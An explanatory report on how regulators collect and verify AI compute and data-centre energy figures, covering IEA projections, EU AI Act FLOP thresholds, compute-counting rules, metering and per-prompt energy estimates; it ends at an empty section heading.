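# How Regulators Collect, Verify and Tighten AI Compute and Energy Reporting

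## What is reported, and what it means to tighten it

AI compute and energy reporting requires companies to tell a public authority how much computation they use for artificial intelligence and how much electricity their data centres draw. Data centres are buildings full of servers, many of which also run email, payments and video, so the electricity they draw exceeds the amount used for AI. Energy law places the reporting duty on the data centre's operator, while AI law places it on the model's developer. Both kinds of law are new, but governments have spent decades measuring greenhouse gas emissions, checking the measurements and lowering the limits, so many of the procedures an AI regulator might want already exist in emissions regulation.

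Data centres' electricity use is growing fast from a small base. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) that they used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, the unit used on household bills. That is 17% more than in 2024, and use by data centres that focus on AI rose 50%. Total electricity demand grew 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Data centres used about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh consumed worldwide that year, an IEA total cited in Changemakr Asia's *Global electricity demand set to accelerate through 2027*.

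In April the agency expected 950 TWh by 2030. By November, in its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, it had raised the figure to about 1,000 TWh (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). That figure comes from the agency's "stated policies" scenario, which includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but leaves out pledges with no firm policy behind them (Evans, 2026, *IEA*).

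### From computation to emissions

Regulators ask about three quantities: computation, electricity and emissions. Each leads to the next, but the conversion is loose at every step.

Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part, such as 0.37 × 2.9. An AI model is a very large collection of such numbers, called parameters, and everything it does is arithmetic on them. FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, measures the speed of computation rather than the total amount.

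Developers use FLOP at two stages. In training, they adjust the model's parameters until it fits its data, and the total FLOP used to produce the model is its training compute. In inference, the finished model produces outputs for users or other systems, and the FLOP used for this is inference compute. One answer takes very little compute next to a training run, but models produce an enormous number of answers. *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that inference takes as much as 80–90% of the computing power used for AI. The boundary between the stages is not sharp, because developers often fine-tune a trained model, which means training it further on narrower data. Training Bloomz-7B, a mid-sized language model, took 51,686 kWh, and fine-tuning it took another 7,571 kWh, about 15% more, according to figures in *AI,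 Climate, and Regulation* (Ebert, Alder and colleagues, 2024).

An example with invented round numbers shows how FLOP convert to kilowatt-hours. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ (one quadrillion) FLOP/s runs for one hour and draws one kilowatt, including its share of the server's power. No real job keeps a chip at its peak speed, partly because the chip has to wait for data. The share of peak speed that a job achieves is called utilisation, and in this example it is 40%.

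- Computation: 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 3,600 seconds = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP
- IT energy: 1 kW × 1 hour = 1 kWh
- Data centre energy: 1 kWh × 1.2 = 1.2 kWh
- Emissions: 1.2 kWh × 400 grams of CO₂ per kWh = 480 grams of CO₂

IT energy is the electricity that servers, storage and network equipment use. The building uses additional electricity, mostly for cooling and to cover losses in its power supply. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the building's total energy use divided by its IT energy, so the 1.2 in the third line means the building uses one fifth more energy than its IT equipment, and 1.0 would mean no overhead. Ebert and colleagues put the world average for 2023 at 1.58.

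If utilisation falls to 20%, the same 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP takes two hours and about 2 kWh. Reported compute doesn't change, but electricity use nearly doubles, falling slightly short because a chip draws less power while waiting than while working. PUE can stay at 1.2 because it only compares the building's energy use with that of the computing equipment inside it. *Measuring and Standardizing AI’s Energy and Environmental Footprint to Accurately Access Impacts* (Jhaveri and Palat, 2025), a policy memo for the US government, compares PUE to a car gauge that shows whether fuel leaks on its way to the engine but not how far the car goes on a gallon.

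The last step, converting electricity use into emissions, depends on where the electricity comes from and which accounting method is used. Location-based accounting uses the local grid's average emissions rate. Market-based accounting uses the buyer's contracts and certificates, so a company on a coal-heavy grid can report close to zero emissions if it holds enough of them for clean power. Jhaveri and Palat cite an analysis of Meta's data centres in 2022, in which emissions were 273 tonnes of CO₂ by the market-based method and more than 3.8 million tonnes by the actual grid mix, nearly 14,000 times as much.

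### Why governments want each number

Electricity figures matter first to grid operators. Data centres accounted for around half of the increase in US electricity consumption in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. They are also concentrated in particular places. Tanner and colleagues put their share of local demand at 42% in Frankfurt and nearly 80% in Dublin, so an Irish grid planner can't rely on the worldwide figure of 1.7%. American grid operators typically plan for gradual growth, but a single new AI site may need 100 to 1,000 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized city.

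Planners also have to guess which projects will be built. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, counts 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. Running at full capacity all year, they would use about 438 TWh, nine tenths of what the world's data centres used in 2025. Actual use will be lower, because developers tend to request bigger grid connections than they need at first and add servers gradually, and the IEA expects that some planned projects will never be built. But a grid operator who can't see the actual load has to either build for the full request or risk building too little.

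Outside estimates are also hard to reconcile. Tanner and colleagues relay an estimate that data centres would use nearly 1,050 TWh by 2026, which would require consumption to more than double in one year from the IEA's 2025 figure. *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (孙, 2026) relays an industry projection of 774 TWh by 2030 for China alone. The IEA's projection of 1,000 TWh for the entire world would then leave 226 TWh for all other countries, including the United States, the largest market in 2024. Either one of these two projections is badly off or they count different things, and it is hard to say which without reports from operators. The IEA asks technology companies for more systematic disclosure so that it can improve its projections.

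Climate policymakers need the emissions figure, which depends as much on the fuel as on the amount of electricity used. Kitson reports that the IEA expects natural gas to supply around 60% of the electricity for US data centres by 2030, and coal to supply nearly half for AI data centres in China, while renewables cover around 70% in the European Union. Worldwide, data centre emissions rise by 70% as electricity consumption doubles, so emissions per kilowatt-hour fall by about 15%. In its April projections, the IEA put data centre emissions at around 350 million tonnes in 2035, only about 2% of what the world's electricity sector emits.

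Legislators use computation figures to identify the most capable AI models and impose extra safety duties on them, a purpose that has little to do with the environment. They need to identify these models preferably before release, when capability is hard to measure. But the performance of language models depends strongly on the number of parameters, and bigger models need more training data, as Ebert and colleagues note. Training compute grows with both, and a developer can estimate it before the run starts from the size of the model and the data. The EU's AI Act therefore presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and some US state laws also use compute thresholds.

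If the estimates for inference are even roughly right, a rule about training compute covers the smaller part of AI's computation, so a regulator could know the training compute of every leading model and still know very little about AI's electricity use.

### A meter, a reading, an inspector

Monitoring, reporting and verification (MRV) means measuring a quantity, declaring it to an authority, and having someone else check the declaration. A household electricity meter is a simple example. The meter records consumption (monitoring), the householder sends in a reading (reporting), and an inspector occasionally checks the dial (verification). Each step can fail. The meter may also be counting a neighbour's electricity. The householder may misreport the reading, by mistake or on purpose. The inspector may confirm the reading without knowing what the electricity was used for. This last problem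 is the difficult one for AI, because a data centre's meter doesn't show whether its servers are training a model or streaming films. The inspector also needs to know how large a discrepancy to accept. In formal schemes this limit is called materiality, and a verifier may not approve a report with an error above it.

A ratchet is a rule or procedure by which successive requirements can become stricter but are not supposed to become weaker. For example, the same household might have a limit of 3,000 kWh this year, 2,900 next year and 2,800 the year after, and nobody could raise it again. The Paris Agreement has a softer version for countries, whose successive climate pledges should each go further than the last. An authority can fix the steps in advance, or the law can contain a review clause, which obliges the authority to reassess the rule by a set date and says what it may change. If next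 year's limit depends on this year's reading, a household that could manage on 2,200 kWh has an incentive to use 2,890 instead. Economists call it the ratchet effect when people hold back good performance to avoid a harder target later.

### Four things "tightening" can mean

People who call for tighter AI reporting rules may want any of four changes, and these have very different consequences for the companies concerned.

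Regulators may want to extend the duty to report to companies that had none. Making a voluntary scheme compulsory does this. Jhaveri and Palat propose that the United States start with a six-month voluntary programme and then pass a law covering both data centres and the developers of large models.

Or regulators may want better reports from the companies that already file them: monthly figures instead of yearly ones, separate lines for training, inference and cooling, a meter closer to the servers, or an outside check. Tanner and colleagues find that companies which publish energy figures for their models may leave out training, give the median query where another company gives the mean, or choose market-based emissions. But better measurement changes the reported figures even when nothing in the building has changed. If Meta had switched emissions accounting methods in 2022, its reported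 emissions would have risen into the millions of tonnes with no added servers. A regulator who changes the method has to recalculate the earlier years or give up on tracking the trend.

Changing a reporting threshold is a separate matter. The threshold is the size above which a facility, model or company must report, and crossing it breaks no rule. EU law sets it at 500 kilowatts of installed IT power for data centres, and Ebert and colleagues describe how Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 set a lower threshold of 300 kilowatts. The lower threshold adds paperwork for smaller sites but doesn't require anyone to use less energy. A fixed threshold in FLOP covers more models every year as developers train with more compute, so the rule widens even if the legislature does nothing. Raising the threshold might then only restore its original aim of singling out the top few models, and whether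 that counts as loosening depends on what the threshold was for.

Only a target sets a level of performance, or a total, that the reporter is expected or obliged to meet. The German act sets targets for data centres, which must reach a PUE between 1.5 and 1.2, depending on their age, and run on a rising share of renewable electricity. But PUE is a ratio, so an operator can meet the limit while doubling the size of the site. A cap on total consumption would restrict that growth. The difference is important for AI because, according to the IEA, the energy needed for a given task has been falling at least tenfold a year while total consumption keeps climbing.

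Most AI rules today require reports but set no targets. The AI Act does not cap the compute or electricity a developer may use. The EU's data centre rules, as Ebert and colleagues described them in 2024, require operators to publish their energy figures but do not require any level of efficiency. Tanner and colleagues judge most international frameworks to be voluntary or non-binding, and find that technology companies face few requirements, if any, to disclose their models' energy use in a form that outsiders could compare and verify. The EU directive on energy efficiency does provide a way to move from reports to targets. It required the European Commission to assess the first data centre reports by 15 May 2025 and to submit legislative proposals with the assessment, including minimum performance standards.

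## Counting compute

The AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the count of a model's compute is always an estimate. Developers can calculate it from the model's design or from the hardware that trained it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give formulas for both methods and rules on what to count. The guidelines don't bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. As of May 2026, the Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), offered only the original text of July 2025.

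### From the architecture

The first method needs two numbers: how many parameters the model has, and how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it processes in training. For an ordinary language model,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, which predicts the next token, the chip uses two operations per parameter, multiplying it by an input and adding the result to a running sum. The backward pass, which works out how to correct the prediction, takes two operations to find how the parameter should change and two more to carry the error back to the previous layer of the network. If the developer freezes a parameter so that it no longer changes, the total drops to four.

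This 2:1 ratio between backward and forward passes is a good approximation. *Backward-forward FLOP ratio*, by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, reports that it holds for most layers. The first layer has a ratio of 1:1 because there is no earlier layer to carry the error to, and some networks that train on small batches of data reach 3:1.

Take an invented model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens:

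6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The estimate is a fifth above the EU's compute threshold. Its 10 trillion tokens include repeats. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a model went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its developer has to enter about 10 trillion tokens in the formula.

The formula greatly overstates the training compute of sparse models if it counts all their parameters. Many large models now use a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, so the formula should count only the parameters active for each token. If the invented model activated 20 billion of its 200 billion parameters per token, its training compute would be 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the first answer.

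Long texts cause the opposite error, an undercount, because language models compare each token with the tokens before it, and this work grows with the length of the text even though the number of parameters stays the same. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, checks the formula against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Most of the model's training texts were about 8,000 tokens long, and about 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. A developer who trained mainly on texts of 100,000 tokens or more would need the detailed calculation.

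The European Commission restricts the formula to "large" dense models, defined as those with far more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. This excludes almost nothing, because a model with a billion parameters would qualify even with a context of several billion tokens. The threshold is probably a mistake. The extra compute for a long context depends on how the context length compares with the width of the model's layers, which is typically in the thousands.

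### From the hardware

The second method starts from the chips:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Suppose the invented developer runs 16,000 chips at 40% utilisation, and each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly that of Nvidia's H100. Together the chips perform 16,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 = 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP every second, so the run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes 1.875 million seconds, or about 21.7 days. If the number of chips changes during a run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

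Chip numbers and dates are easy to establish, but utilisation isn't. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20% to 60% for language models, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the manual for its database, gives 30% to 50% for large runs. In its 21.7 days, the invented cluster would have performed 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at full speed, 1.5 × 10²⁵ at 50% utilisation and 9 × 10²⁴ at 30%. Knowing exactly which chips ran and for how long is therefore not enough to tell whether the model is above the threshold.

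Even a measured figure can mislead, because it may include repeated calculations. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them. Recalculating all of them adds two operations per parameter per token, so the chips perform eight instead of six, and the invented run comes to 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the same model. The European Commission lets developers leave this recomputation out, as does the *Issue Brief*, a set of counting principles from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. To do so, a developer who starts from the chips' total operations would have to subtract a quarter.

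Experts disagree about which method should come first. Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the architecture when it has the details, because outsiders usually have to guess at utilisation. The Frontier Model Forum also considers this method more precise. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulators because it is simple, covers any training technique and keeps the model's design private. But they concede that chip logs can't separate work that counts from other work on the same chip. Their advice depends on a definition with few exceptions, and the Commission's definition has quite a few.

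For 23 models with enough published detail, Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They want developers to report both and regulators to use the mean, but they specify the geometric mean in their main text and the harmonic mean in their annex. The act presumes high-impact capabilities only above 10²⁵. If the invented developer's hardware estimate were 1.4 times lower than 1.2 × 10²⁵, the geometric mean would be 1.01 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold, and the harmonic mean would be exactly 10²⁵, which is not.

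### How wrong an estimate may be

The European Commission accepts any method of counting compute if, in the developer's best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30%. Developers must document their assumptions and report the figure to two significant digits. They must also make a first estimate before the main training run starts. At that point they can only forecast utilisation, which is one reason the margin is generous.

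Under the 30% rule, if a developer reports 1.2 × 10²⁵, the true figure may be anywhere between 8.4 × 10²⁴ and 1.56 × 10²⁵. A developer who estimates 9.5 × 10²⁴ is below the threshold, but the true figure could be 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The guidelines do not tell developers to err on the high side, but they do tell those who estimate below the threshold to keep tracking their compute during and after training, so an unintentional underestimate should soon come to light.

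Other proposals for counting compute differ in how much imprecision they allow. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%, such as ignoring the minor operations between a model's main layers. This would leave the invented run above 1.14 × 10²⁵, still over the threshold. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the compute. Leaving out almost 20% would reduce the invented run's reported total to about 9.6 × 10²⁴, below the threshold. They argue that 20% is about the disagreement that remains after averaging the two methods, and that compute thresholds are set at factors of ten. The allowance is reasonable for a model at 5 × 10²⁵ but not for one at 1.2 × 10²⁵, where it determines whether the reported total exceeds the threshold.

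Epoch AI works from public information, so it has to allow an even wider margin of error. Its best grade, "confident", means a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of three of the estimate. For the invented run, that range would be 4 × 10²⁴ to 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is narrow enough for plotting a ten-year trend but too wide for deciding whether one company has to file a notification.

### Which computation counts

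The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. Its recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of the law, extend this to methods meant to improve the model before deployment, including pre-training (the first and usually largest stage), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, though it lists exceptions and warns that these may change as the technology does. For the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which helps determine whether a model is general-purpose, developers count only computation that contributes directly to updating the parameters.

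Number precision is the least controversial item. Chips can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each halving roughly doubles their speed. The Commission, the Frontier Model Forum and Epoch AI all count every operation equally, rather than counting lower-precision operations for less. Erben and colleagues justify this by explaining that a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. The format still matters for the hardware formula, because a developer who trains in 8 bits but uses the chip's 16-bit peak speed will report about half the true figure.

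Erben and colleagues make one exception to equal counting, for BitNet, a type of model that replaces most multiplications with additions. They suggest reducing the 6 in the formula to about 0.16 for large BitNet models. They derive that number from the energy the operations use, so the result is no longer a count of operations. The invented run would fall to 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, although the chips would still perform a very large number of additions.

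Synthetic data, which is training material written by another AI model, is more contentious. Generating each token takes a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a 2025 article written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, estimates that generating data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pre-training the model, but notes that phi-4 is an extreme case.

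The European Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. But if a data generation experiment fails and the developer discards all the output, none of that compute counts. Erben and colleagues would exclude all reusable synthetic data, because developers can also buy or download such data, and an auditor would struggle to tell which model wrote it. They acknowledge that the recital suggests otherwise. I think the Commission had little choice, since the recital names synthetic data explicitly, but the practical objection is a good one.

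Reinforcement learning mixes generation with training. The model attempts a problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour the better ones. Most of the computation can go into the attempts. According to Erben and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that learned Go by playing against itself, spent about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP on searching for each move and only about 10¹¹ on learning from it. Counting only parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of that computation. Erben and colleagues would count the attempts as well, because attempts by one version of a model are of little use for training a different one.

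The European Commission has no separate rule for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks. The general rule covers the attempts because they clearly contribute to the model's capabilities, but the Commission exempts the training of reward models, the separate models that grade them. Epoch AI criticises this kind of gap because a lab may generate millions of responses to build a reward model, and the quality of the grading determines what the main model learns. Such gaps matter more as labs use more reinforcement learning. About 20% of the compute for DeepSeek's R1 went to training after pre-training, and Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months.

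The three counting methods largely agree on failed and experimental runs. The Frontier Model Forum leaves out discarded branches because the final model contains no information from them. The Commission exempts computation that helps only through lessons learnt by humans, which should cover an abandoned branch if the developer reuses none of its parameters or data. These exclusions tie the count to one model, so a company's declared training compute can be far below the total compute its research clusters used.

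A variant of the invented run shows how much these rules matter. The same 16,000 chips run for the same 21.7 days and perform the same 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but they now do three jobs:

- The released model, again with 200 billion parameters, trains on 7.5 trillion tokens: 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- An older model of the same size writes 4.5 trillion tokens of private synthetic data, at two operations per parameter per token: 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
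- A branch of the new model trains on 1 trillion tokens before the developer abandons it: 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| What the developer counts | Total FLOP | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| Released model only | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Released model and abandoned branch | 1.02 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Released model and synthetic data | 1.08 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| All three | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The Commission's rules give the total in the third row, which puts the developer over the threshold. Epoch AI leaves synthetic data out of its own estimates, so it would get the total in the first row, as would Erben and colleagues. The Frontier Model Forum's principles exclude the branch but do not mention synthetic data, so they could support either answer. If the developer published the synthetic data, the Commission's exemption would apply and the total would fall to 9.0 × 10²⁴, even though the model would be the same.

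### Models made from other models

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". The computation consists of training the teacher, running it to produce the outputs, and training the student. Suppose the original 200-billion-parameter model teaches a student with 20 billion parameters, using 10 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Running the teacher takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times as much, and training the teacher took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

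The European Commission does not count the teacher's training toward the student's compute. Its rule on private synthetic data seems to cover the teacher's outputs, which would put the student at 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold. Including the teacher's training would raise the total to 1.72 × 10²⁵. Neither method measures what the student can do. Epoch AI points out that DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. On the other hand, one teacher can train dozens of students, and if its full training compute counted toward each one, even a tiny and harmless student would exceed the threshold.

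The Commission treats a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model as the provider of a new model, with the legal duties that follow, if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the invented model, that limit is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 3.3 trillion tokens of further training with all parameters active and adjustable. A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model counts as posing systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it doesn't.

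The Commission chose a relative limit because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute on a bigger model. It admits that few modifications today reach a third of the original model's training compute. The limit looks high as a guide to capability. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training behind OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10% of the pre-training compute of GPT-4o, its likely base model. That training, together with more computation per answer, raised the score on a test of difficult science questions from 48% to 77%. An outside company that achieved the same improvement with the same training would stay far below the limit.

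When the original developer fine-tunes a model, the Commission adds that compute to the model's total, even after release, so a model already on the market can cross 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI includes the base model in its figure for training compute but records fine-tuning in a separate column, so its figure for a heavily fine-tuned model may be lower than the total under the Commission's method.

Developers can also merge models, for example by averaging the parameters of two versions. The Commission includes the compute that went into all the merged parameters, but it doesn't specify how to count compute when the versions were built from the same model. Suppose a developer makes two copies of the invented model, fine-tunes each with 10²⁴ FLOP on different data and averages them. Adding up the total compute behind each copy gives 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but that counts the original run twice. Erben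 and colleagues would count it once, which gives 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

They are more lenient with models that combine existing models as the experts in a mixture. For ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each, they would count the largest single figure, 10²⁵, rather than the sum, 10²⁶. They concede that a developer could exploit this by hiding compute in the smaller components. The Frontier Model Forum treats parts that were trained together as one model and counts all their compute. It treats a chatbot and a separately trained safety filter as two models, even if users always see them together.

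### Inference compute

None of these methods counts the computation a model performs for users towards its training compute, though that computation can easily be larger. The invented model needs about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so processing 30 trillion tokens takes as much compute as its entire training run. A service that handled a trillion tokens a day would reach that total in a month.

Whether a forward pass counts towards training compute depends on how its output is used. Writing an answer for a customer is inference and is not counted, but if the model writes the same answer as private training data for a successor, the computation counts towards the successor's total. The European Commission also excludes evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, because these diagnose the model without improving it.

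Leaving out inference made more sense when a model's abilities were nearly fixed at the end of training. Developers can now improve results by letting a model run longer on each answer or giving it tools such as web search and a coding environment. Epoch AI cites OpenAI's o3, which scored significantly higher with tools than without, although its training compute was the same.

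## Counting energy and emissions

The hypothetical training run keeps 16,000 chips busy for 21.7 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, the cluster draws 22.4 megawatts and uses 11.7 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 11.7 million kWh, of IT energy over the run. In a building with a PUE of 1.2, total use is 14.0 GWh. The run causes 700 tonnes of CO₂ emissions on a grid that emits 50 grams of CO₂ per kWh, and 5,600 tonnes on a grid that emits 400 grams. Each of these figures depends on where the developer puts the meter and which accounting rules it follows.

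### Where to put the meter

Electricity enters a data centre from the grid and usually passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which supplies backup power during outages. Power distribution units then split it among racks of servers, where it reaches the chips inside each server. The operator can measure electricity use at any of these points.

| Where the developer measures | Energy over the run | Problem |
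|---|---|---|
| Sensors on the AI chips | 5.8 GWh | Misses the rest of the server, cooling and power losses |
| Server or rack meters | 11.7 GWh | Misses cooling and the building's power losses |
| The building's grid connection | 14.0 GWh | Includes every other tenant |

The first row assumes that each chip draws 700 watts, the rated maximum of Nvidia's H100. The gap between the first two rows is often smaller than it is here. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper that proposes a standard method for companies, attributes 10–20% of a server's power to its ordinary processors, memory and network cards.

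Ebert and colleagues compare these levels and recommend that AI developers report at the server level, adding up the metered energy of only the machines they use. Chip sensors are easy to read, but most other parts of a server have no sensor. A building's meter captures everything, but it measures a developer's energy use correctly only if no one else uses the building, and its reading depends on both the model's demands and the cooling's efficiency. Server energy depends mainly on the developer's own choices, such as the size of the model and the quality of the code. If the invented developer moved to a building with a PUE of 1.58, total use would rise to 18.4 GWh, but the servers would still use 11.7 GWh. Reporting server energy and PUE separately therefore shows whether the developer or the building's operator caused a change.

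Not every data centre can measure at this level. Ebert and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by the Green Grid, an industry consortium, in which 66% of data centres could track power at least by rack and about a third could track it by server. EU rules make the UPS the main measuring point, partly because operators that rent out space have no access to their customers' equipment. A UPS reading is good enough for a developer that fills a whole hall, since little else draws power between the UPS and the racks, but it can't separate the power use of two tenants that share a UPS.

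Without a meter, a developer can estimate energy use by multiplying chip-hours by the manufacturer's peak power rating. Ebert and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit, because hardware rarely runs at its peak. But it is an upper limit only if the rating covers the whole server. The hypothetical run takes 8.3 million chip-hours, and at the chip's rating of 700 watts that gives 5.8 GWh, half of what the server meters would show.

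Energy use also depends on the number format, which the FLOP count does not reflect. If the invented chips ran in 8 bits instead of 16, at twice the peak speed but the same power and the same 40% utilisation, they would finish the same 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in under 11 days. IT energy would halve to 5.8 GWh, and the building's total would fall to 7.0 GWh. The saving would be smaller if the faster chips spent more of their time waiting for data. If that lowered utilisation to 30%, IT energy would be 7.8 GWh, a saving of one third.

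### Dividing a shared building

Now suppose the building also houses a streaming company. During the run, the two tenants' servers use 20 GWh and the whole building uses 24 GWh. If the operator divides the total in proportion to server energy, the developer's share is 14.0 GWh. If the operator divides it by revenue and the developer pays 70% of the rent, the share is 16.8 GWh. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* accepts both approaches for cloud companies that report AI and other services as one figure. Usage is the better basis for a regulator because, under a revenue split, a price change shifts reported energy between customers even if their consumption stays the same.

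A customer can't do this division without data from the operator. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act requires data centres to tell customers each year how much energy is attributable to them, and Ebert and colleagues want the EU to extend that duty to cloud providers everywhere.

Dividing energy between training and inference is harder, because training happens once and the model may then serve users for years. The white paper compares a trained model to a factory machine. Accountants spread the emissions from making the machine over everything it produces. For a language model, that means dividing training emissions by the number of tokens the model will process in its lifetime, a number no developer of a leading model discloses. If the invented run emits 5,600 tonnes, training adds 0.056 kilograms of CO₂ per million tokens if the model processes 100 trillion tokens, and 0.56 kilograms if it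 processes 10 trillion. A developer that retires a model early should raise the figure for the tokens the model did process, but by then customers will already have filed reports using the lower figure.

It is also unclear which training to include. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took 5.7% of OpenAI's compute budget in 2024, while research and development took 64.5%. If the invented developer had the same ratio, and energy followed spending, it would have used about 158 GWh on research and development in addition to the 14.0 GWh for the final run. For distillation, the white paper borrows a rule from recycled aluminium, where the recycler counts the energy used in reprocessing but not in the original smelting. The student model's total would include the energy used to run the teacher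 but not to train it. The European Commission seems to treat compute the same way.

Given these disputes, the white paper advises developers to report training emissions on a separate line. That seems right for regulators too, because they can recalculate a separate figure later if the accounting rules change.

### Energy per prompt

For years the best-known figure for AI's energy use was 3 watt-hours (Wh) per ChatGPT request, supposedly ten times as much as a Google search. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) traced the figure to a 2023 remark by the chairman of Google's parent company, who had no connection to OpenAI. He said that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a search. Someone multiplied that by 0.3 Wh, Google's 2009 figure for a search. Of 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use, 53 repeated the 3 Wh figure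 or the tenfold comparison.

Google published its own measurement in August 2025. The median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 Wh and caused 0.03 grams of CO₂. Both figures exclude training. The energy figure covers the AI chips, the rest of the server, idle machines kept ready for higher demand, and the building's overhead. The emissions figure is market-based and includes emissions from making the hardware.

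Moving the boundary changes the energy figure a little and the emissions figure a lot:

- Google's average PUE is about 1.10, so leaving out the building's overhead lowers 0.24 Wh to 0.22 Wh.
- At the average US grid rate of 341 grams per kWh, the electricity alone would cause 0.08 grams of CO₂, well over twice Google's figure.
- *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* suggests a default of 0.1 kilograms per million tokens for training and assumes that Google's median prompt involves about 500 tokens. Together these add 0.05 grams, which is more than everything Google counted.

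A median also can't give total energy use. If nine prompts use 0.24 Wh each and the tenth sets off a long automated task that uses 12 Wh, the median is still 0.24 Wh but the mean is 1.4 Wh. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts would miss five sixths of the energy.

Outside estimates tend to be too high for ordinary prompts. The white paper cites one that put a medium-length Gemini prompt at 1.6–2.2 Wh, around seven to nine times Google's median, though the two prompts may not have been the same length. It also cites a study of open models which found that laboratory benchmarks overstate energy use by 4 to 20 times, mainly because they handle one request at a time while commercial services handle many together. But averages for simple chat leave out the most demanding uses. Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues report tests in which reasoning models, which write out long intermediate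 steps before answering, used on average 30 times as much energy as models without that ability.

More company figures would settle some of this, but few exist. Like Google, the French developer Mistral has published per-prompt figures, but neither company gives its total usage or describes a representative prompt. Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues therefore consider the two disclosures impossible to compare. According to the white paper, Google was still the only developer of leading models with per-prompt figures this detailed as of August 2026. Amazon's cloud business launched an emissions console for customers in April 2026, but it has no per-token figures, and Microsoft's equivalent does not separate AI from other services.

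### Grids, contracts and certificates

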